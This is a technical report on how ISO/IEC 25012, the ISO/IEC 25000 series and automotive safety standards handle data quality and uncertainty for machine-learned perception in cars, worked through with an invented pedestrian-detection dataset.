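# Quality models for machine-learned perception in cars: what ISO/IEC 25012, the ISO/IEC 25000 series and their successors cover, and what they omit about uncertainty

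## Machine-learned perception, safety assurance and the sources of uncertainty

A driving system, whether it only brakes in an emergency or drives the whole route, needs a perception component to describe its surroundings before it can make decisions. This component typically turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby road users, each with a position, a size and a speed. Most such components now contain machine-learned models, because hand-written rules cope badly with the variety of coats, postures and lighting in which a pedestrian can appear. Safety assurance is the work of showing, by argument and evidence, that a vehicle with such a component poses no unreasonable risk. For this work, engineers use two families of international standards, namely safety standards for road vehicles and quality standards that divide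 the quality of software and data into named, measurable characteristics. Most of these standards took shape before learned models were common in cars, and they were mostly written without considering the uncertainty that arises when a component learns its behaviour from a finite sample of data.

### Training, testing and the missed pedestrian

The core of a camera-based perception component is usually a detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class ("pedestrian") and a score between 0 and 1. To train one, people first label the objects in many images with boxes and classes. These labels are called the ground truth, which means only that engineers treat them as correct. The network then predicts boxes for an image, a formula measures how far the prediction is from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce that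 distance. Training repeats these steps many times over the whole training set. Engineers hold back some of the labelled images, one portion for tuning settings such as the score above which a box counts as a detection, and another for the final test. All the labelled images are development data, as distinct from the images that the finished car receives on the road.

In the test, a predicted box counts as a hit if it overlaps a labelled box enough, commonly when the area they share is at least half the total area they cover. A labelled pedestrian with no such box is a false negative, and a box with no pedestrian in it is a false positive. Lowering the score threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

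An invented dataset makes the arithmetic concrete. It has 100,000 labelled camera frames with 250,000 pedestrian boxes, and 10,000 of the frames, with 25,000 boxes, form the test set. Suppose the detector misses 700 of those 25,000 pedestrians. Its miss rate is 2.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6% to 3.0% if each box is an independent draw. (It isn't. Frames come in sequences from the same drive, so the honest interval is wider.)

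A single miss is rarely a hazard, because the next frame arrives a few hundredths of a second later. Misses that persist are more dangerous. The planning software works from the object list alone, so if a pedestrian is missing from the list, the car keeps its speed. At 50 km/h a car covers nearly 14 metres every second and, braking at 7 m/s², needs about 14 metres to stop. If the pedestrian first enters the list at a distance of 12 metres, full braking without any delay still leaves the car moving at about 18 km/h when it reaches them. A detector that loses one person for two seconds can therefore be much more dangerous than one that misses people only in scattered single frames, even if both have the same miss rate.

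The object list can also contain errors. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes uncertainty about existence (a missed road user, or a ghost), state (a speed estimate that is too low) and classification (a pedestrian listed as a cyclist). Any of these errors can lead the planner to choose a bad manoeuvre. For instance, a ghost pedestrian can make the car brake hard in front of a lorry.

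### Malfunctions and functional insufficiencies

The older of the two established safety standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary that opens the series, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part of the system to fail. Engineers start with the whole vehicle and judge, for each hazardous event, how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the people involved could still avoid harm. From this they derive an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least stringent) to D, and a top-level requirement called the safety goal. Development then follows a V-shaped process in which engineers refine the safety goals into requirements for the system, the software and finally its single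 units, then work back up, testing each level against its requirements. The 2018 edition is still current. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of its successor's eighth part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, opened on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope excludes "the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems), that is, how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. A detector that misses 2.8% of pedestrians even though its hardware and software have no faults has a problem of nominal performance.

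ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that gap. In its introduction, ISO notes that a system can behave hazardously even without any of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. ISO calls the cause a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming either of the specification or of performance. Examples include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input, which ISO says matter particularly for systems that use machine learning. An insufficiency does harm only when a scenario exposes it, and ISO calls the circumstance that does so a triggering condition. For example, if a detector does poorly with people under umbrellas, rain at a bus stop is the triggering condition. Engineers look for such conditions, change the design or restrict the function, and evaluate the remaining risk separately for known and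 unknown scenarios. In a table that maps causes of hazardous events to standards, ISO assigns the insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence to ISO 21448 alone. Hoss and colleagues found that the standard's 2019 predecessor gave examples of what to verify in perception but left open how to carry out the tests. ISO is already revising the current standard and opened a study of a working draft in July 2026.

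Whether a given miss rate is tolerable depends on where and how the car drives. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, including road type, weather, light, speed and traffic. A manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, uses this approach throughout. In the version Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a manufacturer that claims acceptable perception performance must support the claim with at least the false negative and false positive rates, and may choose the further metrics itself.

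### A training set in place of a specification

ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance, but it poses a deeper difficulty for learned components. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, start from the left side of the V model, where each step down assumes a complete description of what the component must do, so that engineers can verify the next refinement against it. The purpose is to let an assessor trace a hazard through the safety goal and the requirements to the software that prevents it.

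With a learned component, the line breaks near the bottom because nobody writes down the rule by which the detector should recognise pedestrians. The training set takes the place of that rule, but it is necessarily incomplete, since it contains only some of the inputs the car could meet and doesn't specify anything about the rest. Training is not verification. It makes the model correct on the training set by construction, within the limits of the model and the algorithm, but doesn't establish how the model behaves on other inputs.

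Salay and colleagues doubt that engineers could write the missing specification, and credit the point to Spanfelner and colleagues, who made it about driver assistance in 2012. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and psychological research suggests that rules capture such categories only in part and that people also rely on examples. A person pushing a bicycle, a child in a carnival costume and a worker half inside a manhole are all pedestrians, and no list of necessary and sufficient conditions includes them all while excluding statues and posters. Partial specifications are still possible. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would allow a check to discard some false positives.

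Incomplete training sets are a problem specific to machine learning, but a hand-coded detector would also face the difficulty of defining "pedestrian". Salay and colleagues therefore do not rule out learned components in safety-critical perception, and they think such functions may require machine learning. For these functions, they recommend replacing the demand for a complete specification with specifications for the training set, measures of how well it covers the possible inputs, and protection against the errors that remain. One form of protection is to use redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them signals a likely failure.

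A requirement that the detector shall find 99.9% of the people whom human labellers mark within 50 metres is testable, but the percentage means nothing until someone fixes which streets, seasons and hours the test images come from, and who counts as a person in them. The choice of data thus becomes part of the specification. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes this shift more generally. Assumptions that engineers used to state explicitly are now contained in the architecture and the training data, and assumptions about where the system may operate are contained in the test data. The paper judged automotive standards to be behind general AI standards in recognising this dependence. ISO/PAS 8800, which ties properties of datasets to vehicle safety, has since begun to fill that gap.

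Salay and colleagues analysed the 2011 edition, and some of their advice is now dated. They recommended against end-to-end systems, in which one network maps sensor data directly to driving commands without producing a separate object list to test. Ullrich and colleagues list such architectures among the directions the field is taking. The argument about specifications is stronger for these systems, since "drive well" is surely harder to define than "pedestrian".

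### Quality models and the ISO/IEC 25000 series

If a training set does the work of a specification, a defect in the data is a defect in the specification, and engineers need some way to measure it. Quality models offer one. The draft vocabulary from ISO/IEC (2026) (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission) defines a quality model as a "defined set of characteristics and of relationships between them" that serves as a framework for setting quality requirements and evaluating quality. Each characteristic names one aspect of quality, sometimes with sub-characteristics below it. A quality measure puts a number on the characteristic by means of a formula, and measure elements are the quantities that enter the formula. Applied to the labels of the invented dataset, the levels look like this:

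| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Quality model | The data quality model of ISO/IEC 25012 |
| Characteristic | Accuracy, one of its fifteen |
| Quality measure | 1 − A/B |
| Measure elements | A = boxes that a reviewer finds wrong (5,000); B = boxes reviewed (250,000) |

The result is 1 − 5,000/250,000 = 0.98. If reviewers instead check only 1,000 randomly chosen boxes and find 20 wrong, the formula again gives 0.98, but the accuracy of the whole set could plausibly be anywhere between 0.97 and 0.99. The ratio alone does not distinguish the two cases. It also does not directly measure how often a detector trained on these labels will miss someone on a wet evening.

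ISO/IEC 25012 belongs to the ISO/IEC 25000 series, known as SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). Three of the series' models matter for a driving system, and ISO/IEC (2019) pairs each with a standard of measures:

- product quality, for the software and the system themselves (ISO/IEC 25010, with measures in 25023);
- data quality (ISO/IEC 25012, with measures in 25024);
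- quality in use, for how far a product meets people's needs in a specified context, such as a driver in city traffic (ISO/IEC 25019, with measures in 25022).

Other parts cover requirements, evaluation and extensions to newer technologies, including AI. The case for using such models is fairly modest. ISO/IEC's guide to them, *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2024), criticises quality assurance for concentrating on what a system does and neglecting its other attributes, and a shared list makes those attributes harder to overlook.

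Kläs (2018) observed in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that most data quality models, including ISO/IEC 25012, take the perspective of a human decision maker, and that existing models largely deal with structured data. They lack measures suited to images and video, the data that detectors in perception systems work on.

### Model fit, input quality and scope compliance

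Data-driven uncertainty is doubt about whether a model's output is correct, which arises because the model learned its behaviour from a finite sample of data. An error rate on a test set captures this uncertainty only on average. The 2.8% miss rate is an average across 25,000 pedestrians, but the planning software has to act on a single frame, with its particular lighting and amount of dirt on the lens. Kläs, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, classifies this uncertainty by its source, using a scheme developed earlier with a colleague.

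Model fit covers uncertainty from the limits of the learned model itself, which remains even when the image is clean and the surroundings are familiar. For example, a detector might miss a child half hidden behind a parked van on a bright, dry afternoon because such cases were rare in its training set. Kläs uses the classical statistical division of this error into bias, variance and irreducible error. Bias arises when the model is too simple for the relation it has to capture, variance arises from which examples happened to be in the sample, and irreducible error remains whatever the model. More training data reduces variance, while a more complex model reduces bias but tends to raise variance.

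Input quality covers the additional uncertainty from degraded input, such as when the same child on the same street is seen through raindrops on the camera. (Kläs calls this data quality, which is easily confused with the quality of the development data.) The invented test set shows why input quality should be assessed separately. Suppose 20,000 of the 25,000 pedestrians appear in clear frames, where the detector misses 400, and 5,000 appear in rainy frames, where it misses 300. The miss rates are 2% in clear frames and 6% in rainy ones. The overall figure of 2.8% overstates the miss rate in clear conditions and is less than half the true rate in rain. The difference of four percentage points between clear and rainy frames is the part attributable to input quality.

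Scope compliance concerns use outside the conditions for which engineers built and tested the model. Kläs gives the example of a recogniser tested on German traffic signs and then used on American roads. Conditions can also change within Germany, which introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone. In other cases, the data may never have matched the intended scope. If the recording cars drove only from May to October, the images contain no snow. A test set drawn at random from the same recordings contains none either, so the measured miss rate does not cover driving in snow. The relevant data property is representativeness, which is how closely the make-up of a dataset matches the conditions of use.

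The boundary between input quality and scope compliance depends partly on the choice of operational design domain. Heavy rain counts as degraded input if the system's domain includes it, and as a breach of scope if the domain excludes it.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers more often split uncertainty in two. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and collecting more examples of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the literature is inconsistent about both the definitions and the supposed causes of the two types. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* counts disagreement between human experts over an object's exact boundary as aleatoric, and adds that complex problems usually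 involve both types.

A single source can contribute both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Model fit includes irreducible error, which is aleatoric, and bias and variance, which are largely epistemic. Input quality looks aleatoric because further training cannot restore the information lost in a rain-blurred image, but if the detector saw few rainy images in training, part of the extra error is epistemic. Uncertainty about scope is mostly epistemic. For assuring a car, classifying uncertainty by source is probably more useful than classifying it as aleatoric or epistemic, because each source implies specific checks. Engineers can estimate model fit from clean test images. To assess input quality, they need tests on degraded images and a way to measure degradation on the road. For scope compliance, they must compare the dataset with the intended domain before release and monitor for departures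 from that domain afterwards.

A standard or method can handle one of the three sources of uncertainty thoroughly and leave the others unaddressed. It can also act too early or too late. A check of the training set during design cannot detect a lens that gets dirty on the road, and a monitor in the moving car cannot add winter data that the training set lacked. An assessment of each standard, safety case and runtime method should therefore establish which of the three sources it measures, and whether it does so in design, in test or in use.

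## ISO/IEC 25012 applied to a labelled driving dataset

### A standard for business data

ISO/IEC 25012 was published in December 2008 and written with business information systems in mind. Its introduction says that most business processes depend on the quality of data (ISO, 2008). It then lists problems common in large companies' databases, such as defective records that leave customers dissatisfied and old systems that must work alongside new ones. Two other problems on the list also affect carmakers. Organisations acquire data from others whose production process is weak or unknown, as a carmaker does when it buys labels from an outside firm. Data also often outlasts the software written for it, and engineers may train several generations of detector on the same recordings.

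The model covers all types of data, including images, that a computer system retains in a structured format. It therefore applies to the 100,000 frames of the example dataset but not to images that a car processes and discards on the road. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares ISO/IEC 25012 with two other data quality frameworks and concludes that none of the three was designed for training data. Datasheets, which record how a dataset was created, have since filled part of that gap.

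ISO/IEC 25012 does not seem to be under revision. ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025, so the first edition is still current after eighteen years. However, ISO is preparing to replace another standard in the series, ISO/IEC 25022, which covers measures for quality in use, with one numbered 25000-22. ISO/IEC's draft vocabulary still lists 25012 and its companion 25024 under their old numbers.

### The fifteen characteristics

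ISO/IEC 25012 divides data quality into inherent and system-dependent quality. Inherent quality is the potential of the data itself to satisfy needs, according to the definition reproduced in *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris, 2025). System-dependent quality is the degree to which a computer system reaches and preserves that quality. *ISO 25012*, a page on a web portal about the series, gives the example of backup software, which makes data recoverable. Five characteristics are purely inherent, three are purely system-dependent and seven are both. Precision, for instance, depends on how carefully a labeller places a box and on whether the file format can store its corners to the pixel.

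None of the definitions mentions driving, but most are easy to apply to it. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) restates accuracy as the degree to which data correctly represents the true value of an attribute. In a labelled frame, an accurate box marks a real pedestrian and fits closely. arc42, a project on documenting software architecture, explains credibility in its summary *ISO/IEC 25012* as trustworthiness for the people who use the data. For labels, that depends largely on who drew them and who checked them.

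| Point of view | Characteristic | In a labelled driving dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Accuracy | Each box marks a real pedestrian and fits closely |
| Inherent | Completeness | Every frame has its weather and time tags, and every box has a class |
| Inherent | Consistency | No box duplicates another, and a pedestrian does not become a cyclist in the next frame |
| Inherent | Credibility | Engineers have grounds to trust the firm that drew the labels |
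| Inherent | Currentness | The streets, vehicles and signs look as they do today |
| Both | Accessibility | Labellers, engineers and assessors can all open the frames |
| Both | Compliance | The recordings respect privacy law and the company's own labelling rules |
| Both | Confidentiality | Only authorised staff can see faces and number plates |
| Both | Efficiency | The files load fast enough for training and take no more storage than necessary |
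| Both | Precision | Box corners are exact to the pixel and timestamps to the millisecond |
| Both | Traceability | A log shows which car recorded a frame and who drew or changed each box |
| Both | Understandability | A newcomer can tell what the class names, units and coordinates mean |
| System-dependent | Availability | The training computers can read the data when they need it |
| System-dependent | Portability | The labels survive a move to another labelling tool |
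| System-dependent | Recoverability | A backup restores the dataset after a disk failure |

The fifteen characteristics differ a lot in how much they affect whether a detector will miss a person. Recoverability hardly matters, but traceability matters more than one might expect. If a labeller misread the instruction about people on scooters, a log of who drew which box lets engineers find and correct all of that labeller's work.

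A company that claims conformance must show that it has addressed each characteristic, give reasons for leaving one out, or set up its own categories and map them to ISO's. It doesn't have to reach any particular level of quality.

### From a characteristic to a score

ISO/IEC 25024 (ISO, 2015), last confirmed in 2022, provides the measures. An evaluator first chooses a characteristic and a target entity to measure, such as a data file or a data dictionary. The evaluator then applies a measurement method to a property of that entity to get the measure elements used in the formula.

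For label accuracy, the target entity is the file of 250,000 boxes, and the property is whether a box is correct. The method is for a reviewer to look at the frame and decide.

ISO measures syntactic and semantic accuracy separately. A box with the class "pedestrain" has a syntactic error, which a spelling check finds. If the class is correctly spelled "pedestrian" but the box surrounds a person pictured on an advertising poster, the error is semantic, and someone has to look at the image to find it.

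Suppose the reviewer draws 2,000 boxes at random and finds 30 wrong. The accuracy, 1 − A/B as before, is 1 − 30/2,000 = 0.985. Weather and time tags are present on 99,000 of the 100,000 frames, so their completeness is 0.99. A script finds that 500 of the 250,000 boxes duplicate another box around the same person, which gives a consistency of 1 − 500/250,000 = 0.998.

Only the accuracy score comes from a sample. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.979 to 0.989, which corresponds to between 2,600 and 5,300 wrong boxes in the full set. The scope of ISO/IEC 25024 excludes the statistical significance of random samples, so an evaluator who wants the interval has to find the method in another source.

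ISO also sets no pass marks, on the grounds that acceptable values depend on the system and its users. That is reasonable for a standard that covers payroll records as well as camera frames, but it means a carmaker must justify why 0.985 is acceptable. ISO acknowledges that a number of the measures lack empirical validation but still considers the set a good base for improvement.

### Rainy nights

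Once someone fills in the 1,000 missing tags, the make-up of the dataset looks like this:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 62,000 frames | 27,500 frames |
| Rain | 10,000 frames | 500 frames |

Only 0.5% of the frames, 500 in total, show rain at night. If the camera recorded ten frames per second, they cover 50 seconds of driving, possibly on one street on one evening. A random test set of 10,000 frames would include about 50 of them. Suppose those 50 frames contain 125 pedestrians and the detector misses 10. The miss rate for rainy nights is then 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 14%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the frames come from so few drives.

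The scores for accuracy, completeness and consistency do not reflect this shortage. Deleting all 500 rainy-night frames would make the dataset less suited to its purpose but would barely change the scores. Accuracy would probably rise slightly, since labellers make more mistakes in dark, wet images. Completeness would stay at 0.99 if the deleted frames all had tags, and would rise to 0.995 if they were all among the 1,000 frames without tags.

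This happens because A and B both count things inside the dataset. Whether 500 frames are too few depends on how often the car will drive in rain at night, which is a property of the operational design domain. If rainy nights make up 3% of the intended driving, the dataset contains a sixth of their proportional share, but if the manufacturer excludes them from the domain, the dataset needs no such frames. The shortage is a problem of scope compliance, and checking individual labels will not reveal it.

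### Pedestrians without a box

An unlabelled pedestrian also leaves the accuracy score unchanged. The reviewer checks only existing boxes, so a person without a box is counted in neither A nor B. Duplicates are easier to find because both boxes exist.

Missing labels harm both training and testing. During training, the algorithm treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background and penalises the network for detecting them. During testing, a correct detection of that pedestrian counts as a false positive, and a miss isn't counted. The test set in the earlier example had 25,000 labelled pedestrians, of whom the detector missed 700, or 2.8%. Suppose another 1,000 pedestrians are visible in those frames but have no box, and the detector misses half of them, which is plausible because small or dark figures are hard for both labellers and detectors to spot. The real miss rate is then 1,200 out of 26,000,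 or 4.6%.

To estimate how many pedestrians are unlabelled, engineers can have a second team label a sample of frames from scratch. Say each team draws 2,500 boxes in the same 1,000 frames, and 2,400 of the pedestrians appear in both sets. The first team found 96% of the pedestrians the second team found. If it found 96% of all pedestrians, the frames contain about 2,600. This estimate assumes the two teams miss pedestrians independently. They probably don't, because someone in a dark coat between parked cars is hard for both teams to see, so the true number is likely to be higher.

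### How far the characteristics stretch

ISO's general definition of data quality is broad enough to cover both problems. It is the degree to which data "satisfy stated and implied needs when used under specified conditions", and a carmaker can state a need for images of rainy nights. The difficulty is finding a characteristic under which to measure whether the data meet that need.

Completeness is the best candidate. As Jung and colleagues restate it, complete data has values for all expected attributes and "related entity instances". A visible pedestrian is an instance of an entity, so a missing box fits the definition of incompleteness almost as written, and the 96% from double labelling can serve as the score. To score the completeness of rainy-night data, someone must first decide how many frames to expect. If 3,000 are expected and the dataset has 500, the score is 500/3,000, or 0.17.

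This makes the term "completeness" less clear. The dataset now has a completeness of 0.99 for tags, 0.96 for pedestrians and 0.17 for rainy nights, and each calls for a different remedy: filling in a field, relabelling frames, or recording more drives on rainy nights. A supplier that reports "completeness 0.99" is correct about its tags, but the buyer may well think the figure refers to pedestrians. Averaging the three gives 0.71, which doesn't help because it hides which score is low.

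The other candidates are worse:

- **Accuracy** could apply to the dataset as a whole, on the argument that too little rain misrepresents the roads. But then a dataset in which every label is right could be inaccurate, and the word would no longer tell engineers whether to correct labels or record more data.
- **Credibility** could cover anything that gives a reason for distrust, which makes it too vague to locate a fault.
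- **Compliance** works on paper. The company writes the desired mix of weather and light into an internal rule and measures whether the dataset follows it. All the substance is then in the rule, and ISO/IEC 25012 contributes only a heading.
- **Currentness** does cover part of the scope problem without any stretching, since images with withdrawn traffic signs are no longer of the right age. It has no bearing on rain.

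It would be clearer to treat representativeness as a separate characteristic, and the existing rules allow this. A company may use its own categories under ISO/IEC 25012 if it maps them to the standard's fifteen characteristics, and may add measures under ISO/IEC 25024 if it lists them. ISO/IEC 5259-2 later added representativeness as a characteristic.

### A tool for image datasets

ISO largely left others to apply the measures to images. Jung and colleagues compiled an inventory of measures from ISO/IEC 25024 and ISO/IEC 5259-2, and all the measures in it that mention images or bounding boxes come from ISO/IEC 5259-2.

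The *Data Quality Evaluation Tool* from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, scores image datasets on attributes such as accuracy, consistency and completeness. It first runs technical checks, such as computing how much bounding boxes overlap and computing image hashes, short fingerprints that allow a quick search for duplicates. Semantic tests look for faulty annotations. The tool then converts the results into these scores and writes them to a machine-readable file, with logs that let people inspect the problematic images. A development team can run it as a standalone program or as a step in an automated pipeline.

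One would use the overlap check to find the 500 duplicate boxes in the example dataset. The check needs a threshold, however, and a child standing directly in front of a parent can produce two boxes that overlap almost as much as a true duplicate. Hashes also require judgement, because a car waiting at a red light records dozens of nearly identical frames, and someone has to decide whether these are a defect or normal driving data. Neither check will find a pedestrian without a box, because both compare items already in the dataset.

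### What an evaluator still has to decide

Jung and colleagues argue that companies hardly use the ISO measures because the standards don't explain how to make the judgements the measures depend on. For example, ISO measures syntactic accuracy as the ratio of accurate values to values that need to be accurate, but doesn't explain how to decide whether a value is accurate. Existing software doesn't fill this gap either. Papastergios and colleagues found that one function of a tool often relates to several quality characteristics, and one characteristic to several functions.

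People have usually solved this by writing business rules, such as the permitted values of each field. In *Data Quality Certification using ISO/IEC 25012*, Gualo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) applied the two standards in three organisations. They judged certification worthwhile for those organisations, but identifying the rules took longer than any other step.

Jung and colleagues make each measure computable by specifying four components:

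- the subject, which is the column or table that receives the score;
- the units, which are the things to count;
- the reference, which holds whatever outside information the judgement requires;
- the condition, which gives each unit a value between 0 and 1 for how far it meets the requirement.

The score is the fraction of units that meet the condition. In the hand check, the units are 2,000 boxes, and the reference is the reviewer's rule for a correct box, perhaps an overlap of at least half with a box the reviewer draws. If the required overlap were 70%, 120 boxes might fail instead of 30, and accuracy would drop from 0.985 to 0.94 even though the labels hadn't changed.

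The score also depends on the unit counted. Jung and colleagues found that ISO's term "data item" can refer to a single cell or to a whole column, depending on the measure. For the example dataset, completeness is 0.99 if the evaluator counts frames. It is 0.995 if the evaluator counts tags and each of the 1,000 incomplete frames lacks only one of its two tags. The direction of the scale also varies, since 0 is the best value for measures that ISO calls a "risk". Expressed as a risk, the 500 duplicates would give 0.002.

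After specifying a measure, an implementer sorts it into one of three categories. Some measures need only the data, such as a count of missing values. Others need parameters, which software can learn from clean reference data or an expert can set. The rest need human judgement and are hard to automate. Data file completeness from ISO/IEC 25024 and the representativeness ratio from ISO/IEC 5259-2 both belong to this last category, and are probably the measures most relevant to the problem of the rainy nights. The remaining guidelines are to set the parameters, bring all scores onto one scale, and validate each measure by adding errors to clean data and checking that the score falls.

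### Experiments with the automated measures

Jung and colleagues implemented 20 measures in an open-source library, *dqmeasure*, which works on single tables. Seven measures need only the data, and the other thirteen also need parameters. In the first experiment, they divided a hospital dataset of 1,000 rows into five parts, learned the parameters from four and put errors into the fifth. As the errors increased, the scores fell or stayed level, except that a measure meant to penalise repeated values improved because every typo created a new unique value.

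Syntactic accuracy fell by 0.488 when half the values in a column contained typos, but by only 0.004 when half were swapped with other values from the same column, because each swapped value was valid in itself. This is the most instructive result for image labels, since a "cyclist" label on a pedestrian is the same kind of error. A semantic measure, for which a large language model judged each value in the context of its record, fell by 0.567 on the swaps.

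The second experiment used 745,380 synthetic patient records and a model that predicts which patients will fall. As the error rate rose to 50%, the model's ability to rank patients by risk declined from 0.879 to 0.776, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The quality scores that reacted to the errors also declined. This result gives the measures limited support because the experiment tested only input quality in use. The errors were only in the records that the finished model had to classify, and the training records stayed clean. A perception team would mostly apply ISO/IEC 25012 to its development data, where the effect of defects remains untested. The rising error rate also caused both declines, so they don't establish that a quality score of 0.95 on a new dataset predicts any particular performance.

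All the measures except the one based on a language model took less than two minutes each on 41 million records of New York taxi trips. The exception needs about 30 milliseconds per record, which Jung and colleagues extrapolate to roughly two weeks for the full table. At that rate, 250,000 boxes would take about two hours, although a model that has to process images would surely be slower.

The most serious limitation is the reliance on clean reference data. Jung and colleagues warn that parameters learned from this data inherit its errors and gaps, so a wrong value that occurs in the reference passes as correct, and a valid value missing from it counts as an error. If a carmaker took its reference data from summer drives, the weather tag "snow" would count as an error the first time it was entered.

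## A gap analysis of the ISO/IEC 25000 series for automated driving

Besides ISO/IEC 25012, a carmaker needs the ISO/IEC 25000 series' models for product quality and quality in use. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, checked how much of the series still works when a system contains learned models. They tested whether an engineer could still obtain each number in the series' formulas. All three worked at DENSO, a large Japanese car parts supplier.

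### Four traits and 366 measure elements

The study starts from four traits of learned models:

- They have no requirements specification. Engineers train them on examples, so the conditions in which a model should work are only implicit in the data.
- They have no design specification. An algorithm sets the parameters, and retraining after a small change can alter the behaviour of the whole model.
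- They have low robustness, which means that a slight change in the input can change the output drastically. Kuwajima and colleagues also include the difficulty of capturing rare cases under this trait.
- They have low transparency. Engineers can record the activity inside a neural network but can't explain what it means.

Kuwajima and colleagues paired each of these four traits with every measure element in three quality models: 179 elements in product quality, 126 in data quality and 61 in quality in use. They left out a fourth model, for IT services, because it has no measure elements. This gave 366 × 4 = 1,464 pairs. A pair counted as affected if the trait made the element impossible to measure or caused engineers to underestimate it. They found 20 affected pairs, or 1.4%.

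| Trait | Product quality | Data quality | Quality in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirements specification | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| No design specification | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Low robustness | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Low transparency | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |

The preprint's subtotals for product quality add up to 17, but its stated total and its itemised list both give 15. The difference comes from modularity and replaceability, for which the preprint counts two affected elements each but lists only one, so 15 is probably right. The figure of three for data quality counts pairs, which involve only two different elements. The version that Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2020) published in *Machine Learning* reaches the same main conclusion, that the missing requirements specification and low robustness have the greatest impact on the existing quality models.

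### Functional correctness of a pedestrian detector

One measure of functional correctness is X = 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. For conventional software, B comes from the specification and A from testing against it. If the specification of a central-locking controller lists 40 functions and 2 of them fail their tests, X is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95.

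For an emergency-braking system, "detect pedestrians" could be one function or hundreds. As Kuwajima and colleagues point out, pedestrians may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas. B depends on how finely someone divides the task, and so does the score. Take the detector that misses 700 of 25,000 pedestrians, and suppose that a function counts as correct if the detector misses at most 3% of the pedestrians it covers:

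| Functions considered | Miss rates | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.8% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear; rain | 2.0%; 6.0% | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fine day; fine night; rainy day; rainy night | 1.5%; 3.2%; 5.9%; 8.0% | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |

All three rows use the same detector and test images. "Not measurable" is slightly too strong for B, since anyone can count the functions after fixing a division. But the formula provides no basis for preferring one division over another, so a supplier could choose the one with the best score.

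A remains uncertain even when B is fixed. Suppose the 3.2% on fine nights comes from 190 misses among 6,000 pedestrians. The 95% interval then runs from 2.7% to 3.6%, so a different sample of frames could move this function below the limit and raise X from 0.25 to 0.5. Low robustness adds to this uncertainty. A conventional function that handles one input correctly will usually handle a nearly identical one correctly too, so a tester can pass the whole function after a limited number of tests. But a detector can find a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian after a change too slight for a person to notice.

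When explaining the formula, Kuwajima and colleagues attribute the problem with A to low robustness and the problem with B to the missing requirements specification. They are less careful in their itemised list, where they name A under both traits and omit B.

### Intervals and outliers in data quality

Both affected elements in data quality belong to accuracy. One is the number of data items for which an engineer can define a required interval of values. For a field that stores vehicle speed, the engineer might require a value between 0 and 250 km/h, and a script can then count the violations. Such an interval is nearly useless for a camera image, because every pixel value in a typical image lies between 0 and 255, whether the frame shows a sunny street or total darkness. Useful intervals would specify conditions of use, such as how dark a scene may be or how few pixels a pedestrian may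 cover before the detector stops being reliable, but nobody has written these down for a learned model.

The other element, the number of outliers, accounts for two of the three pairs. It is used in a measure called "risk of data set inaccuracy". Without a requirements specification, engineers have no definition of a normal image and so cannot decide which images are abnormal. Rare cases may also never appear during data collection, which would make the count too low.

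Treating outliers as a risk can also cause problems when they record rare but real events. In a payroll table, an outlier is probably a typing error, and correcting it improves the data. A frame of someone crossing a motorway in a wheelchair is also an outlier, but deleting it could remove the only example that might teach the detector to recognise such a person.

### Failures, redundancy and contexts of use

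Several of the remaining pairs concern reliability. Mean time between failures is operating time divided by the number of failures, and the failure rate is the number of failures divided by observation time. Kuwajima and colleagues expect the number of failures to be too low in both measures, because the rarest failures may not occur during a test of realistic length. If a test fleet drives 300,000 km without a perception failure, the true rate could still be as high as one per 100,000 km at 95% confidence. The mean time between failures would be undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

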